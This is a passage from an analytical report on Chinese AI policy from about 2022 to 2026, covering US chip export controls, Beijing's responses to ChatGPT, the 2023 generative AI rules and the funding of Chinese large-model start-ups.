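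China first objected with a complaint to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, then began to impose trade restrictions of its own. In May 2023 the CAC told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory company Micron. In July the Commerce Ministry announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would need licences. It did the same for some kinds of graphite three days after BIS announced the October 2023 rules. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes this as a cycle of retaliation, which later spread to rare earths.

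According to Singer and Sheehan, the first rules had a modest effect because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia kept designing new ones that complied. But they point out that nobody knew this in late 2022, when the controls seemed a major and perhaps existential risk to Chinese AI. Even with the stockpiles and new Nvidia chips, shortages constrained some companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

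### The H20, the H200 and Beijing's own limits

In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20 as well, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The administration reversed the decision in July. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare earth magnets, so China's control over rare earth supplies had evidently helped bring it about.

Lutnick also said that selling chips would get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". As openDemocracy notes, the remark brought to mind the Opium Wars. On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor", a hidden means of access or control. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it.

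The same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200, a much more powerful chip. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the United States began considering H200 licences case by case in January 2026 and approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then restricted the imports. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland.

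AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for running finished models. The companies clearly wanted more, as the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan (about $0.9 million).

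On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping any. She did not explain why the shipments had stopped.

The day before, the United States had restricted another source of computing power, the American chips that Chinese companies had been renting in other countries' data centres. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their users, and that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need additional licences. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, so the term in the title of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence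 Technology* (2026) does not refer only to machines far beyond human ability.

China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Chinese officials were protesting limits on access to American chips while keeping hundreds of thousands of those chips out of the country. The two positions are compatible if officials want to decide for themselves how much China depends on the United States.

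### The chip fund and the whole-nation system

China's main financial response has been the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. This national government guidance fund buys shares in chip manufacturers, designers and equipment makers.

| Phase | Founded | Capital | Most recent of these US measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan (about $23 billion) | None |
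| Second | October 2019 | 204 billion yuan (about $29 billion) | Huawei's listing, five months earlier |
| Third | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) | The October 2023 rules, seven months earlier |

The second phase was about 50% larger than the first, and the third about two-thirds larger than the second. The second phase is weak evidence that the government spent more each time the United States tightened its controls. In March 2018, a month before the ZTE ban, Bloomberg had reported that the fund's managers hoped to raise as much as 200 billion yuan, almost exactly what they later raised. The third phase is better evidence, though by then ChatGPT had also given China a reason to want more chips.

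Unlike many local guidance funds, the Big Fund put large sums into real companies. It sometimes invested unwisely or dishonestly, and in the summer of 2022 the party's anti-corruption agency began investigating several of the fund's senior managers.

Chinese leaders also turned to an older method, the "whole-nation system", in which the state concentrates people and money on a few urgent goals, as it did to build the atomic bomb and launch China's first satellite. In October 2019, the party's Central Committee called for a new version suited to a market economy. On 6 September 2022, a party commission chaired by Xi approved a document on using the system to master key core technologies. BIS published its rules a month later, so they can't have prompted that document. The officials who drafted it may have known that BIS had begun to restrict individual chip companies that summer, but they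 were probably responding mainly to what had happened to ZTE and Huawei.

The party created the Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023, five months after the October rules. It put the commission above the science ministry, which had struggled to make stronger ministries cooperate on the 2017 plan. This is the fourth grade of state attention, a body with authority, but the commission covers science and technology in general, not just AI. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads it, said in early 2025 that China would "not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition" in AI, according to ChinaTalk. A government in a desperate race probably wouldn't say that, though he may also have meant to reassure foreigners.

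### Whether the controls drew attention to AI or to chips

The Big Fund came before all the US measures described here. Export controls already existed, and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States had long used a "sliding scale" to try to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies. But nobody had recently cut China off when the fund began in 2014. China was then spending more on imported chips than on imported crude oil, which was reason enough to want its own chip industry.

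AI was not an important part of that reasoning. The State Council gave AI an item in its Internet Plus opinions only ten months later. China needed chips for phones, cars, telephone networks and missiles, and would have wanted to make them even if deep learning had never worked. Its spending on chips is therefore poor evidence of how much it cared about AI, especially before 2022.

After 2022 chip policy and AI policy became harder to separate. BIS set its limits to cover the chips that companies use to train AI, so a chip shortage also held back AI development. In January 2025 the third phase of the Big Fund helped set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). But spending $47 billion on chips doesn't show that the government was pursuing AGI. The sceptic in a debate ChinaTalk staged on this question argues that narrower economic or military aims could justify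 the same sum, which seems right.

The controls plausibly made Beijing value AI more. Washington was willing to give up billions of dollars in sales to keep these chips from China, so Chinese officials could infer that the chips were worth having. BIS even listed some military uses of AI in the rule's preamble. This is close to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, the risk created by drawing attention to a powerful idea, even one that is already known.

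Beijing had valued AI for years before the 2022 controls. By October 2018 AI had a national plan, public money and a Politburo study session. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites as one concern that China "has announced its intent to become the world leader in AI by 2030", which is the goal of the 2017 plan. China's interest in AI therefore helped cause the controls and can't have originated with them.

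The chip controls could still have strengthened the Chinese government's belief that AI was strategically important. But their effect after 2022 is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than eight weeks after the controls were announced. A Chinese official who began to worry about large models in the spring of 2023 had both to think about. Without ChatGPT, the controls would have looked like a problem for supercomputers and surveillance companies, whereas ChatGPT would have looked like something China lacked even if there had been no controls. ChatGPT therefore seems more likely to have changed what Chinese leaders thought of AI, while the controls seem more likely to have changed how they thought China should get it.

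Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports this. Officials kept most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, apparently to protect demand for Chinese chips, even though this somewhat hurt China's own AI companies. If they had thought that AI mattered more than anything else, and that the next few years would settle who controlled it, they would have let all the chips in. They made an exception for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, so they did care about having good models. They may also have been bargaining, or have believed that Chinese chips would soon be good enough. Even so, they acted as if they expected a long competition and feared dependence more than a delay of a year.

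### The reasons American officials gave

BIS justified the 2022 rules mainly on the grounds that China was using advanced computing to improve military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. It argued that China's policy of joining civilian and military research made it hard to tell which chips would end up with the armed forces, so the restrictions had to cover civilian buyers too. BIS did not mention AGI or the danger of AI escaping human control.

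Sullivan had explained the strategy three weeks earlier. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the sliding scale no longer suited the times and that in advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." BIS repeated this phrase in its public briefing on the rules, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). In ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, the export lawyer Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, calls the speech "a transformational document."

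In the speech, Sullivan named computing (including AI), biotechnology and clean energy as the three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade. He also said that sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine earlier that year had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary as well as keep secrets from it, reasoning that did not require a belief in AGI.

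BIS may have had reasons for the rules that it did not state publicly. American law allows export controls for national security and foreign policy, so BIS had to justify the rules in those terms whatever its officials privately believed. A forecast of superhuman AI would also have been easy to mock in October 2022. The lack of any public mention of AGI is some evidence that it was not a widely shared motive in the government, but not strong evidence that nobody had it.

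### Analysts worried about advanced AI

The documented link between these analysts and the rules is mostly that some of them took government jobs. Jason Matheny, the former existential risk researcher, founded CSET in 2019 and joined the White House in 2021. Several colleagues from the centre also went into government, including Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Saif Khan, who had written detailed studies of the chip supply chain. Matheny had left to run the RAND Corporation by July 2022, three months before the rules came out, so he could have influenced their design but not the final decisions.

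These people brought with them the idea that chips are the natural target for anyone who wants to slow a rival's AI. Ben Buchanan, another member of the group, had argued in 2020 that AI rests on algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, but advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. Earlier measures against ZTE and Huawei had used chips to hurt individual companies, but the 2022 rules used them to hold back a country's AI, as one would expect if people who held this theory helped write them.

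The White House also seems to have wanted broader restrictions than the Commerce Department did. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, recalled in WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* that the White House pressed to restrict more items, while Commerce, which is responsible for economic growth, preferred more tailored controls. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". So the officials from CSET may well have made the rules broader than they would have been otherwise.

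It is harder to show that they were motivated by fear of losing control of AI, rather than by a wish for America to have it first. Chhabra explained the administration's technology policy at Brookings (2022) a week before the rules, following Sullivan's outline, which began with investment in American science. CSET also did ordinary security work. Its analyst Emily Weinstein testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on what the measures against Russia could teach about export controls. Some safety advocates do favour controls for cautious reasons, because a country with a comfortable lead can slow down, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei was still calling for tighter ones in 2026. But the public record does not show how much this argument mattered inside the government in 2022.

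Washington would probably have restricted China's access to chips in some form even without these people. It had already restricted chip supplies to ZTE and Huawei, and Eric Schmidt's commission had recommended in 2021 that America stay at least two generations ahead in chips. But without these people, the rules might have focused on military buyers instead of AI as a whole. Chinese AI companies would then have had more chips, and their government would have had less reason to keep American chips out.

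## How the state responded to ChatGPT, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 54 days after the United States announced its chip controls. Chinese planners already knew they were behind in AI at the time of AlphaGo. Singer and Sheehan write that by 2022 many people in the party believed China had largely drawn level with the United States in key areas of AI, and perhaps overtaken it. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and China was publishing about as many AI papers as the United States, if not more, according to Fortune (2023).

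China also seemed to be doing well in large models. In February 2023 Beijing's economy bureau published a white paper on the city's AI industry, and Huanqiu's report on it still described a local model, Wudao 2.0, as the largest in the world. Wudao had 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), ten times as many as GPT-3. After ChatGPT, it was obvious that size alone did not make a model useful.

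China had nothing as good as ChatGPT, and the targets in the 2017 plan had not revealed the problem. The State Council had set a target of over 400 billion yuan for the core AI industry by 2025. In May 2023 the science minister, Wang Zhigang, said that the industry had already passed 500 billion yuan (about $71 billion), as Ma reports in *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC*. By this measure China was two years ahead of schedule.

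Ordinary people could also use ChatGPT themselves, whereas they could only watch AlphaGo play. OpenAI did not offer it in China, but developers there found workarounds. Fortune says that the authorities reportedly shut these down, and that state media called ChatGPT a potential "helping hand" for the American government.

### What ministers said first

At a press conference on 24 February 2023, Wang said that "ChatGPT is very hot indeed" and that one of the government's main concerns was how to strengthen ethical regulation, as Chen reports in *For the Chinese government, ChatGPT may be an advance*. But he also said that such technologies should not be limited too much, according to Dawn's *China sees potential in ChatGPT-like technology* (2023). One of his officials, Chen Jiachang, thought they could be useful in many industries.

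On 5 March, at the opening of the legislature's annual session, Wang admitted that China was behind. In CCTV+'s translation, *China to expand AI application scenarios to serve social, economic development* (2023), he said it might take some time to reach OpenAI's level. The Chinese report, Science and Technology Daily's *直面基础研究难点、用梅西解释ChatGPT……科技部部长王志刚回应热点* (2023), has him saying more vaguely that it remained to be seen. He compared OpenAI to the footballer Lionel Messi, saying that every player dribbles and shoots, but it isn't easy to do it as well as Messi. The comparison implied that China already knew how to build such a system but had to learn to do it better.

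Others were more worried. One lawmaker said that China was playing catch-up and asked for special state projects to close the gap quickly, according to South China Morning Post's *China is playing catch-up in a ChatGPT world, Chinese lawmaker says*. Wang was inconsistent. In the same speech in May, he said that China had a leading position in natural language processing as of 2022, although ChatGPT belongs to that field.

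### The generative AI rules of 2023

The first formal response came from the CAC, the internet regulator. On 11 April 2023 it published draft rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video. In July it and six other agencies issued much softer final rules. The table compares three requirements, using the translations in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

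| Subject | April draft | July rules |
|---|---|---|
| What a model produces | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable, depending on the type of service |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve it in these respects |
| Forbidden output | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining the model | Providers must promptly stop it, correct the problem and report it to the authorities |

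No company could have met the draft's first two requirements, because a large model is trained on more text than anyone can check and sometimes produces false statements. A company can, however, show that it has taken measures to improve its data.

The CAC made other concessions. It exempted research and internal use if a company did not offer the service to the public in mainland China. *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), an analysis by Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) for the law firm Han Kun, argues that this greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing a model. The draft had required a security assessment for every public service, but the final rules require one only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The CAC also removed a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and added promises of shared computing power and public training data.

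The CAC kept political censorship in place. Model output still had to reflect "core socialist values", and the list of forbidden content now included anything that harmed the nation's image. The CAC also added a duty to report illegal content to the authorities and a clause on blocking foreign services that broke the rules.

Singer and Sheehan attribute the concessions to pressure from scholars and companies. Scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March, lobbied quietly. The NDRC, the planning agency, signed the final rules second, after the CAC, which suggests that economic officials had gained influence over the rules.

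The leadership may also have intervened. The CAC approved the rules on 23 May, according to their official Chinese text, six weeks after publishing the draft and 25 days after the Politburo had called for the development of general AI. No public document shows whether the CAC made each change before or after the Politburo meeting.

### The Politburo meeting of 28 April 2023

At a regular review of the economy on 28 April 2023, the Politburo called for "attaching importance to artificial general intelligence", for an environment that encouraged innovation, and for preventing risks. In Xinhua's report, *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023), this passage follows a line on new-energy vehicles. According to the report, the leaders also discussed weak demand, property, local government debt, tourism and the summer's electricity supply.

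In 2023 the published account of a Politburo meeting promoted *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general AI) for the first time, according to Heide in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. This shows that the leaders had noticed a change in the technology, but not that they expected machines to match people, because the term may mean only general-purpose AI. In 2017 the State Council had mentioned general AI once, in a list of mathematical research topics, but by 2023 China's top leaders were discussing it as part of the economy.

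This was still only a mention, and the leaders did not announce a plan or any money. Xi presided, but the published account attributes the sentence to the meeting, not to him. The sentence mattered because it came from the leadership, and every ministry and province studies these accounts for instructions.

### What the cities did

In mid-February 2023, before the Politburo acted, Beijing's city government said it would support leading companies in building models to match ChatGPT (Yang 2023, *Large models benchmarking ChatGPT to be built*). The city was already interested in general AI before ChatGPT. In 2020 it and the science ministry backed a new research centre, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*.

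On 23 May the city issued 21 measures to promote general AI. The official English version (Beijing Municipal Government, 2023) begins with computing power, which the city's documents describe as an urgent need. Heide explains that officials planned to pool and subsidise computing from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, and perhaps give the city's large-model teams priority. The city also wanted to collect good Chinese training texts, pay for research on algorithms, and use large models in hospitals, banks, traffic and government offices. It promised "inclusive and prudential" supervision and help with the CAC's paperwork.

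Other local governments followed:

- **Shenzhen** published an AI plan on 31 May, with a group of AI funds meant to reach 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion).
- **Shanghai** issued measures for large models on 20 October.
- **Anhui** adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and in December helped host a national competition with more than 300 teams. Some winners could get subsidies worth millions of dollars if they moved their projects to the province.

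Some of this was a direct response to the Politburo, which had asked for an "innovation ecosystem" around general AI. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023-2025年）* (2023) lists creating an innovation ecosystem for general AI among its aims, in almost the same Chinese words as the Politburo's. The repetition shows that local officials had received the signal, but it doesn't show that they believed in AGI. Shenzhen's 100 billion yuan was a target for its funds, and most government guidance funds had missed their targets. Huanqiu, reporting on the rush of local plans that summer, already warned against duplicated projects.

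### The industry ministry's 1,024 chips

On 13 September 2023, MIIT invited companies and research institutes to compete for technical tasks in four fields, which Huanqiu lists as the metaverse, humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and general AI. MIIT evidently regarded general AI as one of several promising future industries.

MIIT's *通用人工智能揭榜挂帅任务榜单*, the task list for general AI, called for a large computing cluster by 2025, with at least 1,024 AI chips and a total of more than 500 petaflops, or 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Another task was to make a Chinese training chip capable of 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 312 trillion for Nvidia's A100. A cluster of 1,024 such chips would provide just over 500 petaflops.

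The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate calls such a cluster "a rounding error" beside American ones. This is a little unfair, because 1,024 chips was a minimum, though a low one. A cluster of this size, running at 40 percent of its top speed, could train GPT-3 in about 18 days, but GPT-3 dates from 2020. By early 2025 American companies had clusters of around 100,000 chips. MIIT seems to have been more interested in whether Chinese chips could work together at all than in building the world's best model.

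The list shows what had impressed the ministry. MIIT asked for collections of instructions with human feedback, the kind of data OpenAI had used to make ChatGPT helpful. It also wanted computing clusters that could quickly resume training a Transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, after an interruption. Its targets in December 2017 had been about face recognition, translation and smart televisions.

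### When AI Plus began

Premier Li Qiang called for an AI Plus initiative in the government work report he delivered to the legislature on 5 March 2024, in a passage on the digital economy. The Central Economic Work Conference repeated the call that December. Singer and Sheehan say the leadership announced AI Plus at the conference, but ChinaTalk correctly notes that it was already in the work report.

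A Beijing city plan also suggests that the national AI Plus policy was announced before mid-December 2024. The *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)*, translated by CSET, was meant to carry out that policy, and officials are unlikely to have written a plan for 2024 and 2025 if the policy had been announced so late in 2024.

The name AI Plus was modelled on Internet Plus, a 2015 policy that listed AI last among eleven items. AI was now the main focus, but for more than a year AI Plus had no detailed plan. In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan still called it "a policy meme", a slogan that helped officials get resources for AI projects but did not assign tasks to particular ministries.

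### ChatGPT, the chip controls or the economy

Chinese leaders had other concerns besides ChatGPT in late 2022. The chip controls threatened the supply of hardware for large models, and the economy was in serious trouble. Singer and Sheehan report that growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, one of the lowest rates in decades. Property investment was falling, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. In November and December 2022, people protested in the streets against the government's strict COVID-19 lockdowns. Any of these problems could have persuaded Beijing to do more for AI.

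The chip controls, the weak economy and ChatGPT came too close together for dates alone to show which one led the state to take a new interest in large models, but the wording of official statements helps. In December 2022, when the chip controls were two months old and the economy was already weak, the party's annual economic conference called for faster development and use of AI "and other frontier technologies", according to Huanqiu. This was the same general language leaders had used before. By late April 2023, ChatGPT had become famous in China, Wang had admitted that OpenAI was ahead, and the Politburo was talking about general AI. The economy had meanwhile improved, and the Politburo said growth had been better than expected. ChatGPT is therefore the best explanation for the new interest.

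The economy explains more of the softening of the rules. At the same April meeting, the Politburo called for removing barriers to private companies and encouraged internet platforms to innovate. The NDRC was also trying to make ministries check whether new regulations, on AI or anything else, would harm the economy. Fear of falling behind OpenAI alone would not explain why the government also became more lenient toward other businesses.

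The chip controls mainly affected how officials planned to catch up. In spring 2023 Beijing's city government published a draft AI plan, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, which calls for large models built entirely with Chinese hardware and software. In it, the city also asks model developers to try Chinese chips. But chips were an urgent problem for the city partly because it wanted large models, and ChatGPT had increased its interest in them.

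Earlier drafts of the Politburo's statement or the CAC's rules, with the ministries' comments, would be better evidence than any of this, but the government has not published them. MIIT's competition is a reason not to give ChatGPT too much credit, because the ministry was looking for new industries and would probably have promoted humanoid robots and the metaverse anyway.

If ChatGPT did more than the other two causes to interest Beijing in large models, Western safety advocates had some indirect influence, because OpenAI was founded partly because of worries about AI. But in February and March 2023, Wang was responding to a product that had become popular in China. When he mentioned danger, he spoke about ethics in general terms.

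### Does Beijing loosen control when it feels behind?

Singer and Sheehan explain these years as part of a cycle in which China's leaders relax control and use technology to promote growth when they feel technologically weak, then tighten control when they feel strong. By their account, the government regulated AI lightly from 2017 to early 2020, cracked down on technology companies until late 2022, and relaxed control from ChatGPT's release until DeepSeek's success in early 2025.

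The changes between April and July 2023 and the later delay of a national AI law both fit the theory well. The CAC also accepted more generative AI services, registering 64 in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

Other evidence fits less well with the view that Beijing put catching up first. The CAC published its harsh draft more than four months after ChatGPT appeared and five weeks after Wang admitted that China was behind, so one powerful agency felt no need to relax until others objected. On 31 May 2023, a month after the Politburo meeting, the State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plan for the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023). On that view, Beijing should have been losing interest in new controls by then. Companies also had to wait months for permission to launch a chatbot, even though a government with that priority would have let them launch sooner.

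The theory also combines two causes, technological confidence and economic growth. Singer and Sheehan say these moved together until 2025, which would make it hard to tell which one mattered, but their own figures suggest that they did not always do so. Growth was steady at around 6.5 percent from 2017 to 2019, when regulation was light, and only 2.3 percent in 2020, when the crackdown began. That is some evidence that confidence matters more than growth. However, the public had little AI to use in 2017, so regulators may have had less to regulate.

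Singer and Sheehan also suggest a simpler reason for the easing. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden answer about Taiwan does less political damage than a post that millions read. Regulators may have relaxed because they decided chatbots were less dangerous than they had feared, whatever they thought of OpenAI's lead.

The theory works better if it distinguishes between two kinds of control. In 2023 the government relaxed requirements that made models expensive or impossible to develop, but kept control over the content those models could produce for the public. The government's sense of being behind also doesn't seem to rule out further regulation. According to the official account of an April 2025 Politburo study session, Xi told members in a single sentence to face up to China's remaining gaps in AI and to improve the system for regulating it.

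## Who paid for China's large-model start-ups

In February 2023, Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, announced that he was starting a Chinese rival to OpenAI. This was more than two months before the Politburo called for the development of general AI. Wang was, by his own account, still learning how AI worked. He put in $50 million of his own money for a quarter of the new company, Light Years Beyond, valuing it at $200 million when it had hardly hired anyone.

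Investment is useful evidence of belief because investors lose money if they are wrong. But they can invest in a company that says it is building AGI without believing in AGI themselves. They may expect its chatbot to sell, a bigger company to acquire the start-up, or other investors to soon pay more for the shares. Valuations are weaker evidence than the amounts invested, because a valuation applies the price of the newest shares to the whole company, and nobody has paid that total.

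### The rounds of 2023 and 2024

Many of these figures come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and the companies often listed their investors without saying who led the round.

| Date | Company | Sum | Valuation | Lead or main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Light Years Beyond | $50 million | $200 million | Wang Huiwen |
| June 2023 | MiniMax | About $250 million | About $1.2 billion | Tencent |
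| October 2023 | Baichuan | $300 million | Over $1 billion | Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi |
| October 2023 | Zhipu | About $341 million, the total for the year so far | Not announced | Alibaba, Tencent and others |
| November 2023 | 01.AI | Not announced | Over $1 billion | Alibaba's cloud business |
| February 2024 | Moonshot | Over $1 billion | About $2.5 billion | Alibaba |
| March 2024 | MiniMax | About $600 million | About $2.5 billion | Alibaba |
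| May 2024 | Zhipu | About $400 million | About $3 billion | Included Prosperity7, a Saudi Aramco fund, as a minority investor |
| July 2024 | Baichuan | 5 billion yuan (about $690 million) | About 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) | Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, state funds |
| August 2024 | Moonshot | About $300 million | About $3.3 billion | Tencent |
| December 2024 | Zhipu | 3 billion yuan (about $410 million) | Not announced | Included state investors |
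| December 2024 | StepFun | Several hundred million dollars | Not announced | A Shanghai state investment company, Tencent |

Venture capital firms had promised Light Years Beyond another $230 million, but Wang stepped down in June 2023 because of his health. Meituan bought the company for about $285 million, roughly what investors had put in.

Private venture capital firms supplied much of the early money. Moonshot's backers include IDG Capital and HongShan, which was called Sequoia Capital China until it separated from its American parent. The largest rounds needed richer investors, usually Alibaba or Tencent. Each backed five of the seven companies in the table while also training its own large models. These investments are good evidence that both companies thought large models would matter, but little evidence that either expected a particular start-up to reach AGI, because a company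 sure of the winner would not have bought shares in so many of its rivals.

State funds mostly invested after private investors had already decided which companies were worth backing. A fund with social security money had backed Zhipu in 2023, but government investors became prominent only in the second half of 2024, when funds from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen invested in Baichuan. ChinaTalk notes that several more state funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025. A city may also invest to bring jobs and tax revenue to its own area, whatever its officials think of large models.

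Foreign investors supplied little of the money in these rounds. Prosperity7, the venture fund of Saudi Arabia's state oil company, attracted attention because Saudi Arabia is an American partner and the fund was backing a Chinese competitor to OpenAI.

### How an investment can return as cloud purchases

Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, which Alibaba and Tencent both rent to other companies. An investor that runs a cloud business can therefore get part of its money back as revenue when the start-up rents computing power from it.

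Suppose a cloud company invests $100 million in a start-up, on the understanding that the start-up will spend half of it renting the investor's servers. The investor receives shares worth $100 million and later records $50 million in sales. If those sales cost it $30 million in chips, electricity and staff, the net cost of the shares is $80 million, or less if the servers would otherwise have stood idle.

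Alibaba said it invested about $800 million in Moonshot's funding round for about 36 percent of the company. It reportedly provided part of that as credits for its cloud, as Microsoft had done with OpenAI. Such deals are still risky, but the investor could lose less than the announced sum. It also gains a customer that might otherwise have gone to a competitor, which gives it a reason to invest even if it has no opinion about AGI.

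### China's spending beside America's

ChinaTalk compares the $1 billion or so Moonshot raised with the roughly $14 billion Microsoft put into OpenAI. In early 2025 no big Chinese start-up with outside investors was valued above $3.3 billion, while OpenAI was valued at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion.

Two much larger Chinese sums appeared in early 2025. In January the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years. Alibaba then committed 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three years to data centres and other hardware for cloud computing and AI, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten. ChinaTalk divides both by the number of years to compare them with American spending:

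| Source of money | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Bank of China, 2025 programme | 200 billion yuan ($28 billion) |
| Alibaba, 2025 programme | About 127 billion yuan ($17.5 billion) |
| Google, capital spending in 2024 | $52.6 billion |
| Microsoft, capital spending in 2024 | $75.6 billion |
| Amazon, capital spending in 2024 | $77.8 billion |
| Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, as planned | $100 billion |

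The Bank of China's money is not really comparable with the rest, because much of it will be loans, bonds, insurance and leasing, and loans must be repaid. The programme also covers robots, drones, new materials and biological manufacturing. State banks avoid risk, so a chip factory with orders is more likely to get a loan than a start-up still researching AGI. But the bank named computing centres as a priority, and large models need those.

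Alibaba's commitment is better evidence of belief in large models, because the company was spending its own money on equipment that would quickly lose value if demand did not appear. But its planned annual spending was about a third of what Google had just spent in a year.

### The doubters

Allen Zhu, a prominent Chinese venture capitalist, called believers in AGI "delusional" in 2024 and saw "no point" in talking to Chinese generative AI start-ups, according to ChinaTalk. In February 2025 he said that "DeepSeek is almost making me believe in AGI." DeepSeek was not taking outside money at the time, so he could not have invested in it.

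DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained that venture capitalists wanted quick profits and were reluctant to pay for real innovation. Investors had reason to be cautious about some start-ups. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, pulled back from building the most basic and expensive kind of model about a year after its valuation passed $1 billion.

Singer and Sheehan report that, despite DeepSeek's success, venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups was almost 50 percent lower in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. They attribute the fall to slow growth, regulation and geopolitical uncertainty, and say that state companies and local governments took the lead in funding instead.

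The fall may look worse than it was, because the absence of two large funding rounds could explain most of it. Moonshot and MiniMax had together raised about $1.6 billion in the first quarter of 2024. Total investment in Chinese AI companies has been $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, or about $2.6 billion in an average quarter, according to figures from the research firm PitchBook cited in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026). These annual totals are stable but less than half the 2021 peak of $23.3 billion, so investors were still putting much less into Chinese AI than they had before ChatGPT.

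### American and Chinese limits on American money

In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, and the Treasury's rule took effect in January 2025. The rule was narrower than the ban Lazarus describes. For general models, it forbade Americans to invest in a Chinese company developing one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If the model took between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, as GPT-3 did, they only had to notify the Treasury. The rule also forbade investment in AI for certain military and surveillance uses, and it exempted shares traded on a stock exchange.

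The limits probably also deterred investors they didn't legally cover, because a venture capitalist can't know how large a start-up's next model will be. Singer and Sheehan say many Chinese AI companies have struggled to raise money without American investors.

In April 2026 China added its own restriction. Lazarus reports that the NDRC told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American money without the government's permission. The trigger was Meta's $2 billion purchase in 2025 of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders. Officials evidently thought the start-ups too valuable to let Americans invest in them freely, though they had not imposed this kind of restriction in 2023.

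Moonshot also had to change its legal structure. Chinese technology companies have often put an overseas holding company at the top so that foreigners could buy shares easily. Osawa reports in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* that Moonshot dismantled this structure after Chinese regulators introduced new rules.

### The Hong Kong listings

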